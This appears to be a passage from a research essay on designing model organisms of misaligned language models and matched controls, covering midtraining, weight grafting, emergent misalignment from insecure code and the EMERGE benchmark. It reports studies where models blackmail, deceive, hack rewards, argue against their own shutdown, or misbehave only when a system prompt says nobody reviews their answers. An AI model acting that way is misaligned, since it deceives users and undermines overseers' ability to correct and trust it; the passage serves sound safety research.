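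| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Direct SDF | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | 29 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| Preference coherence | 18 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82% | 92% | 3% | 65% |

The midtrained model believed in PRISM-4 as firmly as the other two, but its belief in unrelated made-up entities was only 5 points higher than the control's. This is good evidence that reality drift comes from the order of training and isn't an unavoidable effect of the documents. Grafting avoided only 34 per cent of the drift here, about half the share it avoided with Qwen's official post-trained version.

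The grafted model also showed the behaviour far more strongly than the midtrained one. Post-training may have weakened what the midtrained model had learnt, but it could not weaken the grafted change, which was added afterwards.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with models released by Cho and colleagues (2026). They had midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about good conduct for AI systems. Before post-training, this model never resorted to blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it, while a control without those documents did so 19 per cent of the time. Nutter and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 32.5 per cent for the midtrained model and 45 per cent for the control. When they grafted the effect of the documents onto the post-trained control, its rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

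The model trained on the documents in midtraining still blackmailed in about a third of the trials, whereas a developer relying on the graft would have expected almost no blackmail. Grafting can show how documents tend to change a model's behaviour, but not how much of that change will survive. It is therefore better suited to making an organism for testing detectors than to finding out whether a real model would end up with the behaviour.

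### What survives when the text comes early

Tice and colleagues studied this survival by pretraining models from scratch. They generated articles, papers and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly, and these made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. The generated documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

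All models then went through the same post-training on about 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs, including some safety examples. The researchers also trained versions in which the synthetic text appeared only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents.

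| Synthetic text | When the model read it | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| AI behaving badly | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| AI behaving badly | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| AI behaving well | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
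| AI behaving well | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The second row is a problem for anyone who wants to build an organism by the most faithful route. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout its training ended up better behaved than the model trained on no synthetic text, and the order was the same on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they don't test this explanation.

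Their experiment also cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the models that read synthetic text throughout saw about 5.5 billion tokens of it, while those that read it late saw about 0.5 billion. The late text had a larger immediate effect despite this, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain that result. The results after post-training are harder to interpret, because either the timing or the elevenfold difference in quantity could have helped post-training reverse the effect. Each condition also had only one training run, and the reported errors cover variation between prompts, not between runs.

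OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a more capable model on the same kind of text. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI (about 340 million tokens per set). A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

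On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The two document-trained models mostly scored alike on seven tests of chat behaviour, with two exceptions. The model trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests in which the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

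Both document-trained models did at least as well on every chat test as the third copy, which skipped that stage. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment, in any form, may make the subject more prominent to the model. But the third copy received no substitute text, so the result could also come from extra training on documents of any kind.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, also saw an effect fade. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that associate AI with compassion for animals, and it scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on questions and answers. After further training on about 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the advantage had disappeared. They nevertheless list survival of later fine-tuning among their findings. Their comparison is also weak evidence about early installation, because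 it started from the post-trained version of Llama and the document-trained version was trained on about 27 times as many loss-bearing tokens.

### A comparison with equal text

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of timing so far in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person comments to about 10 per cent of the documents in a pretraining corpus. In each comment, an imagined assistant reacts to the preceding text according to a written set of values. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 per cent of the training text.

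One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end. For the late model, the researchers reused all the annotated documents in midtraining but computed the loss only on the comments. The loss therefore covered exactly the same tokens for both models, although the late model processed the annotated documents twice, the second time only as context.

After identical post-training on 300,000 conversations, the early 3-billion-parameter model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The late model did no better than a model that had never seen the comments. On a hard test of whether models followed the written values, the early model scored 14 points higher than the late one. But the late model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) at least as well as the early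 one.

The early model's lead was much smaller in an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the training text, at about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hard test. If the lead does grow with scale, small pilot experiments will understate the value of installing the behaviour early. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the results come from a single random seed.

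The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that matched the earlier text. The post-training conversations came from the same generator and followed the same written values as the comments, and the gain did not appear when Minder and colleagues used the same prompts with ordinary answers. Some of what the model had learnt in pretraining did persist without direct support in post-training. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values, the early model still cited that article at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never cited it.

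### Agreement and conflict

These experiments all show that the text a model is trained on before post-training can still affect the finished model, at least on multiple-choice questions close to the text's subject. But post-training can greatly change the size of the effect, and in Tice and colleagues' case it also changed the direction. A measurement taken before post-training is therefore a poor guide to how the finished model will behave.

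The two studies disagree on whether it is enough to add text late in training. Tice and colleagues found that a short stage at the end worked almost as well as including good examples throughout, with 15.2 per cent misaligned choices compared with 13.2 per cent. Minder and colleagues found that comments added late had no effect on how the model answered moral dilemmas. The tests may explain part of the disagreement, since Tice and colleagues' documents covered the same situations as their questions, while no training text in the other study targeted the dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar cases but not to change what it prioritises in new ones. Minder and colleagues' study has the stronger design, because only their early and late models were trained on the same amount of text that counted towards the loss.

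The studies also differ in how far the effect extended. In OpenAI's study, it largely disappeared in chat and agent tests, whereas in Minder and colleagues' study, it carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas. Those dilemmas were still two-option questions, which the researchers scored from the model's probabilities, and post-training had reinforced the same values. Minder and colleagues didn't test any model as an agent, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's on that point.

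There is even less evidence for model organisms. The persona study installed good values, and the documents in the other two studies described how AI systems in general behave. Only Nutter and colleagues' midtraining run trained a model on a specific *AuditBench* behaviour at an early stage and then post-trained it, and that run covered one behaviour in one model, with two random seeds.

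## What must a clean control have in common with the organism's training?

Tice and colleagues could not separate the effect of their synthetic text's timing from the effect of its quantity, and a comparison between an organism and its control can have the same problem. Any difference between the two training runs, apart from the misaligned content, could also explain what the organism does.

### Why the untouched starting model is not enough

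The easiest comparison is with the starting model, because it needs no further training. But fine-tuning changes a model in many ways unrelated to the behaviour researchers want to install. For instance, a model trained on short answers will give short answers, which may leave out a warning about a risky plan.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets that can cause emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training). Averaged over the datasets, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 11.1 in Llama 3.3 70B. The refusal rate fell by 6.3 points in Ministral-3-14B and rose by 3.8 in Gemma-3-4B. These datasets were all meant to misalign the models, but the researchers also cite earlier work in which benign data alone weakened a model's refusals.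 The loss of coherence also affects the misbehaviour rate, which is calculated only from coherent answers. If a quarter of the answers are excluded, the rest may not be a representative sample.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's internal activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes, which find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They measured the cosine between the directions found before and after training, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the two are unrelated. The cosine was 0.97 for Llama models that had learnt to play historical figures and 0.58 for one trained on bad medical advice.

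A probe fitted to the starting model may therefore give inaccurate readings on the organism. After Qwen3-8B was trained on bad medical advice, statements denying historical atrocities moved 0.16 of the way from "false" to "true" on a probe retrained on the organism, but 0.52 of the way on the starting model's probe.

In the midtraining experiment by Nutter and colleagues, comparing the midtrained model only with an untouched one would have greatly overstated the effect of the animal-welfare documents. The midtrained Qwen3-14B scored 49 points lower for preference coherence than Qwen's official post-trained version, but only 2 points lower than a control that was not trained on those documents. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from something the midtrained model and the control shared, probably their post-training, which was far lighter than Qwen's own. The control also gave PRISM-4 and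 its maker a 53 per cent chance of being real, compared with 25 per cent for the official version, although it had been trained on no documents about them.

Kane and colleagues train only a small share of a model's parameters on open examples of a behaviour, expecting a model with that behaviour already hidden in it to pick it up sooner. They compared their own five organisms with trained controls, but compared seven organisms from *AuditBench* only with untouched Qwen3-14B. The *AuditBench* organisms had already gone through transcript fine-tuning and concealment training, which might have made them quicker to learn anything new, and a comparison with untouched Qwen can't rule that out.

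Another of their experiments makes this explanation less likely. In four of their own five organisms, training 5 per cent of the parameters brought out the hidden behaviour about as strongly as training all the parameters, but only when the examples matched that behaviour. A general readiness to learn would have helped with the other behaviours too. Even so, a better control for the *AuditBench* organisms would be a copy of Qwen trained through the same two stages without the misaligned content.

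### The effect as a difference between two trained models

Let $r_S$, $r_C$ and $r_O$ be the rates at which the starting model, the control and the organism show the target behaviour. Then

$$r_O - r_S = (r_O - r_C) + (r_C - r_S).$$

The left-hand side is the total change since training began. The first bracket is the part due to the misaligned content, provided the two runs were otherwise equal, and the second is the part the training would have caused without that content. In the shop example where the control also hid defects, the misaligned content accounts for only 3 points of the organism's 90-point rise.

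Researchers still need the starting model as a third reference point, because the gap between organism and control can also grow when the control improves. Suppose the starting model leaves out warnings 20 per cent of the time, the organism leaves them out 30 per cent of the time, and a control trained to always give warnings leaves them out 5 per cent of the time. The organism is 25 points worse than the control but only 10 points worse than the starting model. The other 15 points come from the control's improvement.

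Starting rates also vary a great deal. On a 100-point scale for the target behaviour, Nutter and colleagues' untouched Qwen3-14B scored 34 for concern for animal welfare and 0 for unqualified praise of Anthropic researchers. Domingues and colleagues allow for such differences by dividing each rise by the room that was left for it:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{trained}} - r_S}{1 - r_S}.$$

On this scale, a rise from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5, the same as a rise from 0 to 50 per cent. Subtracting the control's $\Delta$ from the organism's cancels the starting rate in the numerator and leaves $(r_O - r_C)/(1 - r_S)$.

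Twelve of the thirteen datasets in that study have a control version with the same prompts and harmless answers. Domingues and colleagues trained each control with the same settings as its organism and found that its average $\Delta$ was close to zero. This is good evidence that the harmful answers caused the misbehaviour, rather than fine-tuning on those subjects. But if the harmful and harmless answers differ in length, the organism and its control still train on different numbers of loss-bearing tokens.

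### What has to be equal

- Starting checkpoint. If the organism comes from a later release than its control, it inherits whatever the developer changed in between.
- Loss-bearing tokens. A model that learns from more text has more opportunity to pick up its style and format as well as its content.
- Number of updates. Each update moves the parameters, and the size of the dataset doesn't determine how many there are. Africa and Mani trained their smaller reward-hacking organisms for 5 epochs on about 1,000 examples and their sycophantic ones for 10 epochs on about 20. The first kind therefore processed about 5,000 examples and the second about 200. That doesn't matter for a comparison of one organism before and after treatment, but it does for a comparison between the two kinds.
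- Batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move the parameters. It also means fewer updates for the same data.
- Learning-rate schedule. Many schedules stretch with the run. Africa and Mani raise the learning rate over the first 3 per cent of updates and then lower it steadily, so a shorter run has both a shorter warm-up and a steeper decline.
- Optimiser and its carried-over state. Adam and its variants, the usual optimisers, keep running averages of each parameter's recent gradients, which show how the loss responds to that parameter. If the organism enters a new stage with these averages and the control starts without them, their first updates will differ even on identical data. This mainly concerns researchers who run several stages themselves, since developers rarely release the averages with a checkpoint.
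- Adapter rank and scaling. With rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$, the formula $\alpha/r$ multiplies the adapter's output by 2. Domingues and colleagues use the same two numbers with a different rule, $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, which multiplies it by about 11.3. Two runs can therefore report the same rank and $\alpha$ and still differ more than fivefold.
- Chat template. This is the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A model trained with one template may behave differently under another. Pretrained Qwen3-14B has no template, so for their experiment with harmful advice, Nutter and colleagues used the post-trained version's template in both runs.
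- Seed. The seed sets the adapter's random starting values and the order of the examples. If both runs share it, and share their prompts, they meet the same prompts in the same order. They still diverge once the answers differ, so one matched pair doesn't remove chance. When Nutter and colleagues repeated one experiment with three seeds, the grafted organism scored 42.4, 28.0 and 42.8 for the target behaviour, while the one trained by direct SDF scored 37.6, 39.6 and 38.8. A researcher who had run only the seed that gave 28.0 would have concluded that grafting weakened the behaviour.
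- Every later stage. Concealment training, or training meant to remove the behaviour, has effects of its own. On average, Nutter and colleagues' Qwen organisms scored 5.9 points below the untouched model on tests of ability after direct SDF, and 9.1 below it after concealment training. For the Llama organisms the deficit shrank from 6.1 points to 3.6. If a control skips this stage, researchers can't even predict the direction of the error.

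Two runs are token-matched if they have the same number of loss-bearing tokens, and optimiser-matched if they have the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of updates. Runs can easily be matched in one way but not the other.

### A worked budget

In an invented example, a group fine-tunes an organism and a control on the same 10,000 prompts for one epoch, in batches of 32. Both runs take 313 updates, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.0001 to zero. The organism's misaligned answers are curt and average 120 tokens, while the control's benign answers include explanations and warnings and average 240. The loss is computed only on the answers, so the organism learns from 1.2 million tokens and the control from 2.4 million.

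The two runs are matched on the optimiser but not on token count. If the control turns out more coherent than the organism, that may be because it trained on twice as much text. It may also have learnt to write long answers, which a judge could mistake for careful ones.

Dropping half of the control's data equalises the tokens, but it leaves the control with only 157 updates and cuts the sum of the learning rates over all updates by about half, from 0.0157 to 0.0079. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so one update rarely moves a parameter much further than the learning rate. The sum therefore roughly limits how far any parameter can move during the run, and the control's limit is about half the organism's. If the control behaves better, that may be because training has changed it less.

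| Training run | Prompts | Average answer (tokens) | Loss-bearing tokens | Updates | Summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2 million | 313 | 0.0157 |
| Control, same prompts | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4 million | 313 | 0.0157 |
| Control, half the data | 5,000 | 240 | 1.2 million | 157 | 0.0079 |
| Control, answers matched in length | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2 million | 313 | 0.0157 |
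| Control, fixed number of loss-bearing tokens per batch | 5,000 | 240 | 1.2 million | 313 | 0.0157 |

The cleanest solution is to match the answers in length. The group asks its generator for benign answers of about 120 tokens and keeps only those whose length is within a few per cent of the misaligned answer to the same prompt. This equalises everything in the table and removes length as a difference in style. The group should not cut the long answers off at 120 tokens, because the control would learn to stop mid-sentence.

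If the benign answers can't be shortened without losing their point, the group can fix the number of tokens in each batch instead. For documents, where every token counts towards the loss, packing does this by joining examples end to end in blocks of equal length. In conversations, only the answers count towards the loss, so equal blocks can hold different numbers of loss-bearing tokens. With prompts of 80 tokens, a block of 3,200 tokens holds 16 of the organism's examples, with 1,920 answer tokens, or 10 of the control's, with 2,400. The group therefore has to fill each batch until it holds 3,840 answer tokens, which takes 32 misaligned examples or 16 benign ones. It also has to stop the model from reading one example as context for the next.

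In the last row of the table, the control and the organism have equal tokens, updates and learning rates. Their batches are the same size in tokens, though not in examples, and the control has seen only half as many prompts. That could matter for a question about how widely a behaviour spreads, and the length-matched version would be better there.

### Two published controls

For the control in their midtraining experiment, Nutter and colleagues replaced each animal-welfare document with web text of the same length in tokens, so that the control and the organism trained on the same number of loss-bearing tokens.

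They also used this control to build the grafted model. Both midtrained models had moved away from the pretrained weights partly because of the web text, so Nutter and colleagues subtracted one set of weights from the other:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{control, post-trained}} + (\theta_{\text{documents, midtrained}} - \theta_{\text{control, midtrained}}).$$

The difference in brackets is the effect of the documents beyond that of the same amount of ordinary web text. A plain graft would have added the web text's effect a second time.

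The control is a weaker comparison for the version trained by direct SDF, because that version had an extra stage of training. Either the content of the documents or any next-token training at that point could have caused the SDF version's collapse in school mathematics. Training the finished control on more web text would separate these explanations. The collapse was smaller at lower learning rates, but so was the effect on the target behaviour.

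Sturgeon and colleagues added their control to answer an objection. They had found that models trained on bad medical advice became more committed to false claims than models trained to play historical figures, but the two kinds of model also differed in how they were trained. The role-playing models were trained on 300 examples each, for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002, while the medical models were trained on 7,049 examples, for one epoch at 0.00001. The medical models processed nearly eight times as many examples but at one-twentieth of the learning rate, so it isn't clear which kind was trained more overall.

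They therefore trained new role-playing models on conversations in the character of Ada Lovelace, with the same starting models, hyperparameters and number of samples as the medical runs. They tested each model on 120 false claims. In one test, they had the model assert a claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often it stood by the claim. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from that claim.

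| Samples | Model | Stood by the claim: Lovelace | Stood by the claim: bad advice | Reasoned from the claim: Lovelace | Reasoned from the claim: bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Qwen3-8B | 10.0% | 40.8% | 31.7% | 65.8% |
| 4,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7% | 49.2% | 31.7% | 90.0% |
| 7,049 | Qwen3-8B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| 7,049 | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | 45.8% | 25.8% | 90.8% |

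Sturgeon and colleagues matched the number of samples but did not report token counts. If Lovelace's answers were much shorter than the medical ones, her models were trained on fewer loss-bearing tokens. However, adding 76 per cent more Lovelace samples barely changed how often her models stood by a claim, so a moderate shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 to 50 points.

The internal measurements are weaker evidence. The study tested the Lovelace models with the truth probe on statements that people of her time believed, but tested the medical models on denials and endorsements of atrocities, so a difference between the readings could come from the statements rather than the models. The readings also vary within the study. For Llama trained on all 7,049 medical samples, the shift towards "true" is 0.44 in this comparison but 0.28 in the main results.

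### Equal budgets do not mean equal change

Two runs can match on every item in the list and still move the weights by different amounts. Benign answers are often close to what the model would have written anyway, so their gradients are small and point in no consistent direction. Misaligned answers are less likely under the original model, and their gradients tend to point the same way each time. Suppose Adam moves a parameter by the full learning rate at each of the 313 updates in the worked example. The parameter ends up 0.0157 from where it began if every step goes the same way, but typically only about 0.001 away if each step's direction is random, because the steps mostly cancel.

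Differences between models can have a similar effect. Domingues and colleagues used the same configuration for all eight of their models, but the misalignment rate in Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. They suspect the model's architecture, which let the adapter reach the attention weights in only 16 of the 64 layers.

Training the control until its weights have changed as much as the organism's can remove part of the effect under study. If misaligned answers change the weights more because they are misaligned, that larger change is part of how the content affects the model. A doctor would make the same mistake by comparing a blood-pressure drug with a placebo only among patients who ended with the same blood pressure.

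The size of the change is also a poor guide to behaviour. Nutter and colleagues used risky financial advice to train one adapter on the pretrained model and another directly on the post-trained model. The first was slightly larger (1.66 against 1.57, measured on the matrix $B$ alone). But when it was added to the post-trained model at normal strength, none of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 17 per cent for the second adapter. Training the first adapter for three epochs increased its size to 2.39, and there were still no misaligned answers.

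Matching on the strength of the behaviour, as Nutter and colleagues did for their false facts, suits a comparison of two ways to build an organism, but it can't work for a clean control, which shouldn't have the behaviour. Stopping one run early can also introduce a new difference. Nutter and colleagues' early checkpoint separated real from made-up entities less well than the same model at the end of training (60.3 against 67.4), even though it had trained for less time. If the learning rate was still high when they stopped, the model may not have settled.

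With enough compute, researchers can train two controls, one for as long as the organism and one until its weights have changed as much as the organism's. If the organism misbehaves more than both, the amount of change does not explain the difference. If it misbehaves more than the first but no more than the second, either the amount of change matters or the longer training has given the second control faults of its own.

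## What should the control be trained on, and how can it go wrong?

Researchers have to decide what text to train the control on, even when it has the same training budget as the organism. A control rules out a feature of the training as the explanation for a difference between the models when both models share that feature. For example, if both trained on conversations in a shop, the shop setting can't account for the difference. The table lists five kinds of control text for the invented organism that hides product defects from customers.

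| Control content | In the shop example | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | Unrelated web pages | Any further training would have had this effect | The subject or format of the data had the effect |
| Same topic without the misaligned content | Conversations about products without defects | Acting as a shop assistant was enough | Questions about faulty goods were enough |
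| Same prompts with good answers | The same customers learn about the defect | The prompts were enough | The wording of the bad answers mattered, and not the dishonesty |
| Same harmful output with an innocent purpose | The same evasive answers, requested for a staff course on dishonest selling | Writing such answers was enough | The model changed less because it expected the requested answers |
| Documents describing the opposite behaviour | Articles about shop assistants that always disclose defects | Reading about the subject was enough | The control moved and the organism didn't |

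Web text is the control data that matches the organism's data least closely. In the midtraining experiment by Nutter and colleagues, a language model wrote the organism's documents and people wrote most of the control's web text, so the organism and the control were also trained on different styles of writing. A closer control would be trained on documents that the same language model wrote about the same fictional company, without mentioning the behaviour.

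Documents about the opposite behaviour match the organism's data in subject and style, but they shift the control's behaviour in the other direction. In the late-training results from Tice and colleagues given earlier, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI ended up 30.5 points apart. Only 10.8 of those points separated the model trained on text about badly behaved AI from the one trained without synthetic text.

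One control is rarely enough, because a misaligned answer differs from a good one in several ways at once, including its wording, its usefulness to the user and the motive it suggests. The number of controls a study needs depends on its claim. For testing a detector, good answers to the same prompts are often enough, since the main worry is that the detector responds to fine-tuning on the subject rather than to misalignment. A study of why misbehaviour spreads needs more controls, because it also has to find out which feature of the bad answers is responsible.

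### Insecure code, secure code and code for teaching

Betley and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, adapted from the data for *Sleeper Agents*, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The users hadn't asked for anything insecure. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the paper named emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity.

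*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes the two controls. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as the organism, but in its training data the user requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither control became broadly misaligned.

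The secure-code control shows that training on code doesn't produce the effect by itself. It can't show which feature of insecure code does, because it changes both the code and the apparent motive. Learning to write faulty programs might damage the model in some general way, whatever the reason for writing them. The teaching control tests that possibility by keeping the organism's answers and changing only the user's request. If the loss covers only the answers, both runs are trained to predict the same tokens. Betley and colleagues concluded that the request matters because it explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

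This is a strong design, but the request for vulnerable code also makes such code more probable under the model, so the loss starts lower and training may change the model less. The teaching control might then show no misalignment because it learnt less from the same text. A separate experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, on false answers to trivia questions, gives some support for this concern. They found more misalignment when the training answers had initially been less probable under the model.

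They also retested the original controls and found that the teaching control sometimes gave misaligned answers when prompts resembled its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset with seven seeds and sampled 100 answers to each of the eight standard questions. On the plain questions, both the secure-code and the teaching models gave misaligned answers close to 0 per cent of the time. The researchers then added text to each question that resembled the teaching data. The text mentioned preparing materials for a class and stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. With this text, the teaching models' misalignment rate rose to 7.1 per cent on average, while the secure-code models' rate stayed near zero.

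In GPT-4.1, an innocent purpose had therefore confined the misbehaviour to a particular context, although the original result suggested that such a purpose prevented it. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, the model that Betley and colleagues had studied. The teaching version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3 per cent of the time with the wrapper and 0.4 per cent with a template that made the questions look like coding tasks.

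Even these three datasets don't cover every combination. The secure-code training data contained no teaching requests, so those models can't show whether the requests alone would have made a model sensitive to the wrapper. A model trained on *secure* code requested for a class would test this.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues has the same gap. It tested inoculation prompting, which gives the model an excuse for misbehaviour during training so that it will behave well without the excuse. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, even a harmless prompt that called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. The harmless prompt didn't do this with the original GPT-4.1 or with a model trained on secure code, so it isn't responsible by itself. But the secure-code model was trained without the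 malicious prompt, so it's unclear how much of the effect would also appear after training on secure code with that prompt.

Researchers also disagree about what the original secure-code control shares with the organism. Dubiński and colleagues state that it uses the same user prompts. Domingues and colleagues compared the datasets and put the overlap below 5 per cent. If Domingues and colleagues are right, the secure-code data controls for the topic and format but not for the particular requests, so it would belong in the second row of the table of controls rather than the third.

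Schreiber and Goldstein nevertheless use secure code as the baseline, defining emergent misalignment as the insecure model's misalignment minus the secure model's. They subtract the baseline because training on secure code can also make a model somewhat less aligned. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap with both seeds. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek's gap was 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other.

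In GPT-OSS-20B, the average gap was −0.97, so the model trained on secure code ended up more misaligned than the one trained on insecure code. We would need the starting model's score to tell whether training on insecure code reduced misalignment or training on secure code increased it.

### EMERGE and its one bad control

EMERGE, the benchmark Domingues and colleagues used to compare eight models across thirteen datasets, has a much larger set of controls, with 104 organisms and 104 controls. For twelve of the datasets, the organism and its control share the same prompts. The thirteenth dataset is insecure code, and its control uses the secure-code data.

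Many of the pairs use data from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers then obtained a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each question. All the incorrect sets caused broad misalignment, and the subtle ones caused slightly more. This helps to rule out the explanation that the model was reacting to the absurdity of the bad answers, because the subtly incorrect answers, which look more like the correct ones, should then have had less effect. EMERGE uses the most obviously incorrect version where there is a choice.

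Domingues and colleagues tested the models with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and left out items on the subject of each model's training. Two judge models scored the answers. The table gives the average shift from the starting model on the scale explained earlier, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves as often as possible. The last row averages the models' overall scores, and differs slightly from the mean of the rows above it because some behaviours don't count towards the overall score for some datasets.

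| Behaviour | Organisms | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Overall score, averaged over models | 0.233 | −0.023 |

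The controls hardly changed on most behaviours, so fine-tuning on these prompts did little harm without the bad answers. Loss of ability doesn't explain well why the organisms misbehaved more than the controls. The organisms lost 1.4 percentage points on ability tests and the controls gained 0.1, and across all the models such losses were only weakly related to misbehaviour.

For deception, however, training on the good answers seems to have made the controls more honest than the models they started from. This improvement accounts for about a fifth of the 0.543 gap between organisms and controls.

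One of the 104 controls, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, had an average shift of 0.275, which is higher than the average for the organisms. No other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is the only control dataset that doesn't share its prompts with the organism's, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may explain part of the organism's shift for that pair.

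That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Only 8 of the 104 controls were trained on secure code, and seven of those stayed below the limit of 0.090. If a random accident had affected just one control, there is about an 8 per cent chance that it would have been a secure-code one. The model may matter as much as the data, since Ministral was also the most easily misaligned of the eight models, with an average shift of 0.565 over the thirteen datasets. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the result could also be due to chance. The paper's main text says that the organism and control shared a seed, but an appendix says that their adapter seeds differed.

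One bad control in 104 changes little for EMERGE as a whole, but it could mislead a study with one model, one dataset and one control. If such a study used this control, only 0.025 of an organism's 0.30 shift would seem to come from its insecure code. The researchers might conclude that insecure code is nearly harmless, and they couldn't know that the control was unusual. If they compared the organism only with the starting model, they would make the opposite mistake and attribute the whole 0.30 to the insecure code.

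Repeating the control with a few more seeds would show whether chance caused the shift. If the shift remained, training a control on secure answers to the organism's own prompts would test whether the choice of prompts had caused it, and training one on a different subject would test whether Ministral shifts this way after any fine-tuning.

### Five pairs built around a trigger

A control for an organism with a hidden trigger also has to share the trigger. Kane and colleagues designed their five pairs on Qwen3-8B with this in mind. Their organisms omit warnings, endorse faulty reasoning, leave tasks unfinished, argue against their own shutdown or recommend tempting quick fixes, but only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the answers.

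For each training example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a user's message, an aligned answer, a misaligned answer and two system prompts that had to be identical except for one clause. For example, an assistant for planning fitness events reads in one prompt that reviewers audit its interactions, and in the other that users receive them unfiltered. The organism is trained to give the aligned answer when the prompt mentions audits and the misaligned answer when it doesn't, while the control is trained to give the aligned answer to both. If only the organism then misbehaves when nobody is checking, neither the fitness questions nor the words about oversight can explain the misbehavior on their own.

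That conclusion depends on the control having been trained on system prompts that mention missing oversight. Kane and colleagues write that it was, with aligned answers. But according to a note on their datasets, the controls keep only the rows with aligned answers, and in the organisms' data the rows without oversight have misaligned answers. If those rows were dropped, the controls would still rule out the subject matter as an explanation, but not the unfamiliar clause in the system prompt.

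The organisms and their controls also differ in the amount of training. The organism that omits warnings trained on 7,188 rows and its control on 3,594, both for five epochs in effective batches of 16. That is about 2,250 updates for the organism and 1,125 for the control. The extra rows are partly there to teach the organism to behave well by default, but the researchers could have given the control as many rows by repeating its own examples under more system prompts.

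### A clean baseline that contained the trigger

In all these studies, researchers chose what to put in the control, but a researcher working with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found that software had added something to it. The experiment followed a method from Dubiński and colleagues: take a model trained on bad medical advice, train it further on 10,000 helpful conversations, and look for misbehaviour that survives only in certain contexts. The control was the original Qwen model trained on the same 10,000 conversations.

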